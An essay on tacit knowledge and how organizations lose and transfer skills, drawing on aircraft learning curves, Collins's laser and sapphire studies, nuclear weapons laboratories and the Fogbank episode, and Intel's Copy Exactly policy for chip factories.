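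This is good evidence against very rapid forgetting, but it fits Benkard's estimate reasonably well. If all work had stopped for three months, a λ of 0.96 would have left 88 percent of the stock. On his learning curve (c = 0.63), the next plane would then have taken only about 8 percent more labor. A λ of 0.75 would have meant about 72 percent more, an increase someone would surely have noticed. Strikers also return to their old jobs, whereas a company that lays people off in a slump often can't rehire them.

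Lockheed's contract with its machinists made layoffs more disruptive. Senior workers whose jobs were cut could take the jobs of junior workers, who could then displace others. When the company expanded again, it had to fill jobs from within wherever possible. One vacancy could make as many as ten people change jobs, and many of them needed retraining. According to Lockheed managers, the company provoked the 1977 strike to try to end this arrangement, and the strike ended when management gave in. In Nelson and Winter's terms, Lockheed couldn't improve the routine without breaking the truce.

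### Forgetting by people and forgetting by firms

Benkard notes that a firm can "forget" in this sense when people leave, even if no individual forgets anything. But individuals forget too. In the laboratory study *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then did it again up to 114 days later. The amount they had learned and the length of the break explained 71 percent of the variation in how much they forgot. TriStar workers could spend as long as four weeks on one assembly, so even those who kept their jobs may have gone a long time without repeating a particular step.

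A company's total hours can't show whether the loss comes from people leaving or from people forgetting. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated them by studying ambulance crews in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005, where they could match each emergency to the paramedics who handled it. Suppose that workers who stay keep a share a of their experience from one period to the next, and that the firm keeps the benefit of a share b of the experience of those who leave. If new workers add as much as old ones do, turnover accounts for

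(a − b) / (1 − b)

of the loss. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.7, for example, turnover accounts for two thirds of the loss and individual forgetting for the remaining third. David and Brachet did find that turnover mattered twice as much as individual forgetting in the ambulance companies.

The Liberty ship and TriStar estimates had to assume that a and b are equal, as if a welder who had quit were still as useful to the yard as one who had stayed. This makes λ hard to interpret, because a low value might mean that workers lose their skills quickly or that they don't stay long. A manager would schedule more practice to address the first problem and raise pay to address the second.

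### Whether the firm itself knows anything

None of this requires a firm to know anything beyond what its members know. Individuals have habits, some of which concern their colleagues, and the plant has cranes, jigs and drawings. On this view, "Lockheed knew how to build a TriStar" is shorthand for all of these together. Nelson and Winter's account comes close to this view. According to AcaWiki's summary, they hold that routines ultimately reside in the knowledge of individuals. Foss (2006), in *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?*, observes that their book has had less influence in economics than in management, and attributes this to its chapters on routines and organizational capabilities.

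The usual argument is that routines survive changes of staff. Levitt and March (1988) write that a routine "makes the lessons, but not the history, accessible" to people who were not there when the organization learned them. New members learn the routine through training and imitation. If a shipyard replaces all its workers over twenty years and still builds ships the same way, the skill can't depend on any of the original workers.

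This reply is correct but doesn't refute the objection. At every point in those twenty years, the skill was in the habits of whoever worked there and in their equipment. The ambulance study gives the objection some support, since the companies lost a good deal when people left. Ambulance companies are an extreme case, though, because they have to send whichever crew is free and nearby and so have little chance to match people to tasks. David and Brachet say that this limits how far the organization can make up for forgetting. A firm that can choose who does which job may keep more of what its leavers knew. Shipyards and aircraft plants can still lose a lot of skill this way because, as Benkard notes, their turnover is relatively high.

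The radio experiment suggests a better reply. The objection is right that your knowledge of which colleague remembers the wiring is in your head. But that knowledge stops being useful when the colleague leaves or you move to another job. An employer who hired the members of a good crew one at a time, for different plants, would get all their individual skills but lose much of what made them a good crew.

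If that is right, how people leave probably matters as much as how many do. Someone who joins an experienced crew can learn its habits within weeks or months. When a plant lays off much of its workforce and later replaces them with new people, or moves ten people around to fill one vacancy, many of the workers in new jobs are trying to learn from colleagues who are also new to theirs.

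## Copying lasers and sapphire measurements between laboratories

Unlike new shipyard workers, British physicists who wanted to build a new kind of gas laser in 1970 had no colleagues on site who had made one work. A Canadian defence laboratory had invented the laser. Long before he divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, Harry Collins traced how the ability to build it reached Britain.

The device was the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. A gas laser needs an even electrical discharge, but at high pressure the current tends to collapse into a narrow arc. The Canadians sent the current across the laser instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable, and used pulses too short for an arc to form. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and for instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had built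 the simpler version could make another in a few days.

### Seven laboratories and one laser

For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins located seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to, by asking each one in the summer of 1971 for the names of others. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the original articles. The questionnaire turned up three laboratories, the grant applications four, and the citation search one, all of which he already knew about. He interviewed people at all seven laboratories and later at the five North American laboratories from which the British had learned.

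He also had an unusually clear test of whether someone had acquired the skill. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, he told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve main transfers of information he mapped involved someone moving for a long period, as a visiting fellow, a student or a temporary worker. The information always came from someone who had built the laser. Two people told him they had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

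So one physicist could carry enough of this skill to be worth moving to another laboratory, which is much less true of one person at an aircraft plant. But even someone who had built a working laser hadn't fully mastered the skill. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* mentions a scientist who had difficulty making a second copy of his own working laser.

In *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins 2018), Collins recalls "a very clean result": everyone whose laser worked had spent time with people who had a working one, and those whose lasers didn't work had not. His original paper is messier, reporting that attempts often failed even after a visit and that the builders then went back or telephoned again. Contact with a successful builder was apparently necessary for these laboratories, but far from sufficient.

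The failures to build the laser from written sources are also weaker evidence than they may seem. If "several" attempts means five, a method that works 45 percent of the time would fail all five about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Collins didn't claim that building the laser from written sources was impossible, and he noted that a laboratory might reinvent it without reading anything. Two European laboratories were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version.

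### What the drawings left out

The best example of what went wrong is the lead that connects the laser's top electrode to a large capacitor, which supplies the pulse of current. Collins explained to Physics Today that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead was then too long and had too much inductance, which is a circuit's opposition to changes in current. Anyone who had visited a working laser would have seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode, and would have built one too.

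In a simple circuit with capacitance C and inductance L, the current takes a time of

t = (π/2) √(LC)

to reach its peak. Four times the inductance makes the pulse twice as slow, which presumably gives an arc time to form. The diagram was correct, but a line on a circuit diagram has no length.

The opposite happened with the electrodes of the advanced version. The source laboratory gave out equations for their curved shape, along with the impression that they had to be machined very accurately. One laboratory found it impossible to machine them that accurately. Another British group had made the electrodes roughly, with templates and a file, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that talking to each other could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. In this case there was too much explicit knowledge, and it would have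 helped to know that most of the precision didn't matter.

The source laboratories didn't fully understand the laser either, so they could not simply have written better instructions. One builder had four conflicting theories of how it worked. Another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. A visitor from the original Canadian laboratory noticed this only because of his previous experience. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed, and they gave up without finding out why.

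### Rivals, friends and poor articles

Laboratories failed to learn some things simply because other scientists kept them secret. Nobody refused a visit outright, but hosts might show only part of the equipment, or answer questions truthfully and volunteer nothing, which works well when the visitor doesn't know what to ask. One scientist told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth".

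The British universities feared losing ideas and grants to each other, so nearly all of them learned from one government laboratory, which was far enough ahead to have little to fear. The other six laboratories made fifteen possible pairs, and in eight of these the two sides hadn't known of each other's interest in the laser. Collins told them, but no new contacts followed, even when he deliberately passed on news of useful progress.

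Existing relationships mattered more. Of the twelve transfers, six grew out of earlier exchanges of information and five out of direct or indirect acquaintance. One North American link existed because a scientist had been best man to someone in another department of the source laboratory. Only one transfer began with a letter to a stranger. That link was weak at first, but the laboratory that wrote the letter later strengthened it by placing students at the source laboratory.

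The articles were also part of the problem. Collins told Physics Today that the journals contained "very good information" on building the laser, but in 1974 he had written that the early articles were meant as claims to priority "and little else". A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A failure to build a laser from such an article is weak evidence about whether a good article would have been enough.

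A fairer test was under way as Collins finished his paper. An American university was trying to follow a new article that gave scale drawings, photographs, instructions for making a special tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. He didn't yet know the outcome. In a passage from his 2010 book, quoted in Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, he counts papers this detailed among those that were not enough. But the American attempt could not have settled whether the article was enough on its own, because the builders first phoned its authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, they changed the electrode material.

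### The Q of sapphire

Collins's second case, the measurement of sapphire, involved fewer rivals and better documents. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, because it would add less noise to the signal. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported a Q of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but none got above about 5 × 10⁷ until 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, puts the delay at about twenty years.

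If the crystal rings at a frequency f, the vibration falls to half its size in

t = Q ln 2 / (πf) ≈ 0.22 Q/f

At 40,000 vibrations a second, which was typical of these samples, this is about 37 minutes for Moscow's best value and under five minutes for the best Western one. (Collins writes that the ringing can last tens of years, but this seems to treat Q as a number of seconds.)

The experimenters hung a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread, pumped the air out of the chamber around it, set it ringing with an electric field and timed the decay with a laser. Energy leaks into the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and the losses add up:

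1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(everything else)

Clumsy work therefore nearly always gives too low a value. If the Western crystals were as good as Moscow's, at a measured Q of 5 × 10⁷, seven eighths of the energy loss came from something other than the crystal. But nobody in the West could be sure the crystals were equally good. The Russians had first worked on sapphire for missile guidance, and they let others believe they might have special military crystals.

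In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. A Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty different suspensions with it, but never measured a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they e-mailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had told them. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and they worked together for 90 hours in a week. In mid-June they measured a Q of over 10⁸, and got a similar result from a crystal grown in America.

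The better crystal may explain why the work in 1999 went so much better than the three weeks with the poor one, but it can't explain the result with American sapphire. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford, again on an American crystal and with no Russian present, so the skill had clearly spread beyond the Russian team by then.

Checkhov's methods differed from Glasgow's in many small ways. He used fine Chinese silk thread instead of Glasgow's steel piano wire. He hung the crystal on as short a thread as possible, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in time with the crystal and drain its energy. Glasgow had pumped out the chamber for two and a half hours before every run, whereas Checkhov took half as long and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement.

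The thread also needed grease, but not too much. One method was to hang the crystal in a thicker thread greased with lard, then swap that thread for a fine one, which sat in the ring of grease left by the first. The other was to run the fine thread across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear. The Glasgow group found that only some people had suitable skin, and recorded in their notebooks switching "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

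The Glasgow physicists thought that, above all, they had learned patience. They used to accept a Q if several runs in a morning gave the same value, but Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days before he believed such a result.

### Five reasons knowledge fails to travel

From this case, Collins drew up a list of five kinds of knowledge that people can pick up in person but not from a report. He applied the list to sapphire, but the laser is a clearer example of two of the five kinds.

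| Kind of knowledge | Why a report doesn't convey it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The holder keeps it back, or the journal has no room | Laser builders who volunteered nothing |
| Mismatched salience | One side doesn't think to mention it and the other doesn't think to ask | The very short thread |
| Ostensive | It takes pointing, showing or feeling | How much grease is enough |
| Unrecognized | The holder doesn't know that it matters | The laser's short top lead |
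| Uncognized or uncognizable | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak grammatically | None in the sapphire case |

The last row differs from the others because people may never understand how they do the things it describes. Collins found no knowledge of this kind that the Glasgow group had to learn from the Moscow group, because both had already learned to be physicists.

Several of the details were even in print. The Moscow group's book, published in English in 1985, recommended a fatty film where the thread touches the crystal and gave pork fat as an example. It also included a diagram with a very short thread, though Collins points out that a reader could easily have taken the drawing as schematic. The Glasgow group had also used grease, but a different kind. A reader could learn from the book that grease was important, but not that it was worth spending a week on.

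Gourlay points out in *'Tacit knowledge'* that the Russians knew some details, such as the quicker trial runs, and simply hadn't reported them. He also objects that Collins is calling ignorance knowledge in the cases of the laser's lead and the thread. Thornton makes much the same objection about the lead. The objection is fair for the lead but less so for the thread, because the Russians had found by trial and error that other kinds of silk gave a lower Q. They therefore knew that the thread mattered, even if they couldn't have explained why.

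### How much was tacit in principle

Almost everything that held these laboratories back looks like something a person could write down, once somebody knew it mattered. "Keep the top lead short" and "a rough electrode will do" take one sentence each. The amount of grease is harder to describe. Collins says there is no vocabulary for exact amounts of pork fat, but an experimenter could presumably weigh the thread before and after greasing it. *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer* already has a table of how much a layer of grease improved the Q, by factors from 1.5 to 5.5.

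Collins later concluded that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was tacit for no deep reason. He hadn't heard of tacit knowledge when he wrote the first version of the study, and he changed the subtitle after a referee told him it was his subject.

People did write much of this knowledge down. In *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system* (1976), Maggs tried to bring together everything then known about designing these lasers. *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors* (2016) describes hanging a cylinder in a loop of silk thread as an ordinary part of the method. *CHRONOS Science Program* (2026), a plan for a new detector with sapphire mirrors, lists the suspension, the surface, the quality of the crystal and several other things that affect the measured Q. A physicist who read that list in 1980 would have known which factors to check but not what to do about them.

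But better documents might not have been enough for the early builders. A new experiment has an indefinite number of details that might matter, and at that stage nobody knows enough to choose well which to write down. A visitor sees the frame, the thread and the number of hours people put in, even if the host wouldn't think to mention them. Personal contact therefore seems most valuable early on, and less so as people work out which details they can ignore.

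Collins describes other ways a difficult procedure can become routine. The skill may spread to most people in the field without anyone putting it into words, or someone may build equipment that doesn't require it. Canadian firms were selling TEA lasers within a few years, and one British laboratory that had failed to build its own bought one, which gave it a working laser without the skill to build one.

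Two small studies can't show how common any of this is. Collins chose the laser partly because it suited his argument, and he warned that it was probably untypical. The field was so new that its members had not picked up the necessary habits as students, and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. The sapphire study follows one successful transfer between two groups. In July 1999, about a month after Glasgow's success, an Australian group briefly reported repeating the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire instead of silk. Personal contact was therefore not the only way to reproduce the result, though it may well have been quicker than working alone.

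Each visit also takes up the time of the people who have the knowledge, whereas an article takes no more of its author's time when another person reads it. One of the laser's inventors calculated that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and he told Collins that his own development work stopped for a full year. The helpful British government laboratory became harder to approach as enquiries piled up.

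### Knowing that it can be done

The laser's inventors had gone ahead despite written and spoken assurances that it could not possibly work. Everyone who built one after them had the advantage of knowing that it did. A physicist who used to build a different type, the helium–neon laser, told Collins that "once you know it will go you can do it," but that lining one up takes so much patience that nobody would believe in it without having been told.

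This helps because it tells people how long to keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of success. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a group that gives up after 20 attempts has an 18 percent chance of succeeding, while one that makes up to 165 attempts has an 81 percent chance. Real experimenters learn from their failures, so their chances would be better, but a group that doubts the original result has good reason to stop early.

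Collins therefore proposed that scientists should report how hard an experiment was. A paper might state that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. This would record part of what the Glasgow group called patience. He conceded that such reporting would look like weakness under the current conventions of scientific writing.

Most British scientists first heard that the laser could be made from a short note in *New Scientist*, and they believed it and set to work. Western physicists, however, doubted Moscow's figures for sapphire for years after they were published. The Glasgow group came to believe them after spending a few days in the Moscow laboratory and seeing how carefully the Russians worked. The group then kept trying through months of failure, although its members had still never seen anyone measure a high Q.

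## Whether the ability to build nuclear weapons can be lost

Physicists who wanted to build a TEA laser could always consult someone who had made one work. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) considered what would happen to nuclear weapons if no such person were left. They argued that tacit knowledge can die out if those who have it stop practicing and train no successors, whereas explicit knowledge is almost impossible to lose once enough people have copies of it. If all design and production stopped for "say, two generations", as they put it in the version that MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, later engineers would still have diagrams and instructions but would have to reinvent part of the skill. In that limited sense, people could "uninvent" the weapons.

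Most experts thought that the ability to build nuclear weapons could not be lost. One group of American scholars had compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo. MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed that a lost skill may come back. For example, archaeologists have taught themselves to make stone tools, though nobody can be sure that they do it the way their ancestors did.

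### What the designers said

The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and its rival Livermore, and kept to unclassified matters. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they described these programs as approximations and said it took judgment to know when to trust them. A newcomer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and failed because the subject was "too dynamic".

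This tacit judgment was spread across many people. Younger designers took their results to senior colleagues for review, and no design went into production without extensive criticism from others. When a designer retired, the laboratory therefore lost a check on other people's work as well as that designer's own skill. The factories also depended on the laboratories. When a part arrived with a scratch, the plant often asked the designers whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore answered 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon.

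The designers had a motive to stress judgment, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and their case was stronger if good judgment came only from testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favored a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered. The computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, didn't claim the programs were enough. This is a fair answer, but nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, and simpler ones may need less judgment.

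The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958, and some senior staff left the laboratories toward the end of that pause. Those who remained came to trust their calculations more, and one interviewee recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, the laboratories found that they had badly underestimated how aging affected some weapons. The pause had made their staff overconfident, and they learned this only because they could test again.

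### From 43 people to 3,000

The second part of the argument concerns wartime Los Alamos. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged it only slightly. The physicist Eugene Wigner warned Edward Teller not to join because he thought the design would be easy. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

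Some of the growth came from an extra job the laboratory took on. Much of the rest came from practical problems that the physicists had expected to be simple but that needed people from other fields. This is better evidence of dispersed knowledge than of tacit knowledge because, as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede, the physicists may mainly have lacked explicit knowledge that engineers and metallurgists already had.

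They also looked at how long later programs took to reach a first test:

| Program | Began | First test | Years | Had members of an earlier team | Set out to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

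The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but its leader, Yuli Khariton, later said that his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. He had asked for 70 people and turned out to need many times that number. The British had sent more than twenty people to wartime Los Alamos, and they wrote down what they remembered, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". But none of them had seen every part of the project, and knowing what the finished product was like wasn't enough for them to make it. In 1944, planners expected all of Britain's atomic research to need a staff of under 400. By 1952 it had a staff of over 5,000, with more than 1,000 working on weapons alone.

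Written knowledge didn't make the job quick, but the record gives less support to the idea that personal contact was decisive, as it seems to have been for the laser. Britain had veterans and took longer than the Soviet Union, which had none. Resources may explain this, since Stalin gave his program enormous priority while other British departments were reluctant to release skilled staff. The figures also include the time each country spent producing its own materials, so they can't show how long design took. Every overseas program in the table succeeded at its first test, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admit counts against their argument. Livermore did worse, although it had deliberately tried something different. Its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet its first success came two and a half years after it opened.

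Buying equipment doesn't remove the need for skilled people either. Iraq bought a great deal of equipment abroad from the mid-1970s on and still had no nuclear weapon by 1991. An Israeli air raid was one reason, but MacKenzie and Spinardi also cite a judgment that the program's weak point was a "lack of skilled personnel".

### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore itself had tested whether physicists could design a credible nuclear weapon from published knowledge. The laboratory's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) describes the test, which ran from 1964 to 1967 and was named for whichever country might get the bomb next. The three physicists Livermore hired, who usually worked two at a time, had recently finished their doctorates and had no access to secret information. When they wanted the result of an experiment, they described it in writing, and specialists at the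 laboratory worked out what would have happened. After about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible.

This is strong evidence that a basic design doesn't require an apprenticeship with weapons designers. It also suggests that Oppenheimer's guess about the theoretical work was not absurd, at least for people who start twenty years later and know that a bomb is possible.

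But the physicists only had to produce a design on paper. They never had to make a part, find out why it was faulty or run a factory, which were the kinds of jobs that had required so many people at Los Alamos. They also didn't have to carry out their own experiments, so they never faced an apparatus that failed for no obvious reason, as the laser builders did. The experiment therefore weakens the claim about designers' judgment, at least for simple weapons, but barely affects the claim about production.

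### Fogbank

The United States later lost some of its own production knowledge. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the plant that made it closed after the last W76 was finished in 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, decided to make more Fogbank to refurbish the W76. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff with expertise in it had retired or left.

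A new team reconstructed the process from the records that survived, and the agency built a new plant. In March 2007 the team found problems with the final batches. The agency's emergency effort, "Code Blue", failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year late.

Los Alamos explained the cause in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". According to TWZ's summary, the new Fogbank was purer than the old, and the warhead needed the impurity. The team had to change the process to restore it.

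The original makers of Fogbank probably didn't know that the impurity mattered. If any of them had known, it should have been in the records the new team was using, though there were so few records that this isn't certain. If the makers didn't know, Fogbank is the clearest case of a process that worked although nobody knew why. Interviewing them would then not have helped, as with the laser's short lead, and anyone would have thought the cleaner product was an improvement.

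In their uninvention thesis, MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined a gap of two generations, but in this case about eleven years without production were enough to lose this piece of knowledge. The team recovered it but had to experiment to do so, which is roughly what the two sociologists meant by reinvention.

### Lost knowledge or poor management

The overrun was $69 million, but only $22 million of that went to fixing Fogbank production. Another $23 million paid for developing a substitute. The remaining $24 million kept the plant that assembles the warheads on standby, partly so that its technicians wouldn't lose their skills.

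GAO mainly blames how the agency managed a risk it had already identified. In 2000 the agency knew that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, and it had a sensible plan to open the new plant early enough to leave two years to relearn the process, practice in a small pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules. The agency also temporarily moved money away from the pilot plant. It dropped the substitute until 2007, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, even though its own review of an earlier refurbishment had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". GAO points out that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matches the program's one-year delay.

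The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concluded that poor planning and managerial incompetence contributed at least as much to the problem as the lack of a trained workforce. The Arms Control Association likewise stressed the timetable, the safety dispute and poor oversight. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further and argues that restarting production required only some emphasis.

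All sides had a stake in the explanation. Supporters of a new warhead had cited Fogbank as a sign that the country couldn't maintain its old ones. Nuclear Watch, which wants eventual disarmament, drew the opposite lesson. The agency wanted to show that it had solved the problem. In an August 2009 statement, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces in part, it denied that Fogbank was the cause of the delay in deliveries to the Navy at that time.

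The two explanations are compatible. The agency had to relearn the process because it had lost the knowledge, and the program ran late because managers used up half the time they had set aside for relearning. Better management might have prevented the delay, but the agency would still have had to pay for two years of trial production that people with the old skill might not have needed. Lost knowledge may also have caused some of the bad management. Nobody had built a new manufacturing facility on the site for thirty years, and GAO says this lack of recent experience made problems with construction and safety rules more likely.

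### The laboratories' reply

American nuclear testing ended in 1992, so the laboratories have since faced the problem that MacKenzie and Spinardi described. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* recounts how a laboratory director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories kept the same resources. The resulting program, Stockpile Stewardship, began at $4.5 billion a year and has grown to over $8 billion. It relies on computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

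In 1993 Los Alamos marked its fiftieth anniversary by inviting 22 leading current and former staff to discuss its future. One of them feared that plenty of people would be willing to certify weapons they had never tested, especially their own designs.

The most direct answer to the 1995 thesis is *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), a paper from Sandia, the third American weapons laboratory, by an anthropologist who had spent six years observing people at Los Alamos. It confirms that the fears were real. Staff joked about being dinosaurs, and a senior engineer, worried that younger colleagues might be unable to carry out a test if one were requested, asked how anthropologists "save a dying culture". But nearly fifteen years after the last test, the paper finds the weapons programs "remarkably healthy". Many of the most experienced designers had gone, yet nobody had openly challenged the credibility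 of the arsenal. The paper explains this by arguing that MacKenzie and Spinardi focused too narrowly on technique, and that newcomers also join a community that believes its work is essential, which motivates them to learn and their elders to teach.

That seems right about motivation, but a healthy program doesn't prove that the old judgment has survived. After the earlier pause, the laboratories learned only through a test that their confidence was misplaced, and they no longer have that check. No one has tried the experiment that MacKenzie and Spinardi proposed, either, because the laboratories never stopped working on weapons. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, which he says means taking apart a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and meanings.

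### How Los Alamos passes on what its people know

More than half of Los Alamos staff have worked there for less than five years, according to the physicist Brian Albright in a magazine issue on knowledge (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). He says this makes mentoring and the transfer of knowledge harder. The laboratory's technical workforce is the largest in its history, but its rate of journal publication has fallen. Albright is one of about 90 active Laboratory Fellows, senior scientists who are expected to do research and help develop the next generation of leaders.

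For knowledge that people did write down, the laboratory has built a search tool called Terrier. Its developers first interviewed weapons experts to elicit the main concepts in their field and map how these connect. They estimated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue eight decades of documents by hand, so they use language models to summarize the documents and pick out keywords, which experts can review. Researchers can also question a chatbot that searches more than two million documents and answers with results from them instead of composing a general reply. Jennifer Roos, the project's technical lead, notes that most of the people who created the information have left.

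A better search tool would have helped the Fogbank team find old records sooner, but it could not have found a requirement that nobody had written down. Jason Kritter, who runs the division in charge of the laboratory's weapons data, relies on documents but also stresses mentorship and "the deliberate transfer of tacit knowledge" for lessons that people can't find in manuals or databases.

Much of this transfer consists of supervised practice. In the laboratory's courses for international nuclear inspectors, a trainer gives the class a closed container, and they use a detector to work out what is inside. Over 2,300 university students worked at the laboratory in the 2025 fiscal year, and some learned to operate its particle accelerators.

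Experienced staff also need projects to work on with newcomers, and these can take years to arrange. In September 2025 Los Alamos carried out a type of experiment it had last done in 2007. One of the lead scientists had been preparing it since 2016. Another experiment, begun in 2017, took eight years, during which the team had to cope with the pandemic, design changes and the departure of colleagues. The team has already started on the next one.

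## Moving chip-making processes from one factory to another

Unlike the plant that made Fogbank, a chip factory usually runs day and night, so its staff have little chance to forget how to do their jobs. Chip makers have trouble when they try to use the same process in a second factory, even though the first is still open and its engineers work for the same company and can answer questions. Intel once needed about a year to get a new factory producing as many good chips as the old one.

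### Why a chip process is hard to describe

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines deposit a film on the wafer, use light to transfer a pattern to the film and etch away the extra material, then repeat the cycle for the next layer. Advanced chips now take more than 1,000 steps, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*.

The yield of a production line is the share of its chips that work. If each of n steps ruins a fraction p of the chips, the yield is

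Y = (1 − p)^n

If a process has 1,000 steps and loses 0.1 percent of the chips at each one, its yield is about 37 percent. Cutting the loss to 0.01 percent per step raises the yield to about 90 percent. A process with only 300 steps would yield about 74 percent even at the higher loss rate, so a level of care that was good enough for simple chips can be far too low for complicated ones.

The formula assumes that each step causes damage independently of the others. But a film can have exactly the right thickness and still fail because of stress from a layer that another machine adds later. A thousand steps make 499,500 pairs, too many to test them all for such effects. Intel's engineers found that even air pressure and the temperature of the rinse water could change the results. In one case, the length of an electrode's cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. As with the top lead of the TEA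 laser, someone writing out the recipe would have had no reason to mention the hose's length.

### Improvements that lowered the yield

In the mid-1980s, Intel was losing money to Japanese companies that were better at manufacturing. Craig Barrett, who ran Intel's manufacturing and later became its chairman, describes this period in a 2009 talk, Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly*. Intel had about six factories that nominally used the same technology, but each manager had chosen different equipment and recipes, so moving a product between factories was "next to impossible". TechInsights' *Craig Barrett*, a summary of an interview with him, mentions a costly problem that Intel called "refsnart" ("transfer" spelled backward).

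A factory receiving a new process had to match a list of output measurements but could choose its own machines and methods. Engineers saw the move as a chance to "engineer out" faults in the process, according to Fong's (1998) thesis on Intel's factories, *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces*. Yields were high at the development factory, fell at the new one and eventually recovered, a pattern known at Intel as the "Intel U".

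When Intel moved its one-micron process (a micron is a thousandth of a millimeter), a new factory roughly matched the development line. Two factories that were already making other products adapted the process to their own equipment and methods, and then needed several months of special effort to catch up. The next process, at 0.8 microns, went worse, because a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months and its yields took about a year to catch up. According to Fong, a process was current for only two to two and a half years, so a year was a large part of its useful life.

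Each change probably looked sensible on its own. But an engineer who replaces a pump can't know whether the process depended on some quirk of the old one, as the warhead had depended on Fogbank's impurity. Changes also make faults harder to trace. If a factory's yield drops after two changes, there are four combinations of old and new to consider, and after 20 changes there are 2^20, or about a million.

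### Copy EXACTLY!

Barrett told his senior manufacturing managers that every factory would now use the same equipment and recipe. One of them asked whether they would get to vote. There were 21 people in the room, and Barrett replied that he had 22 votes.

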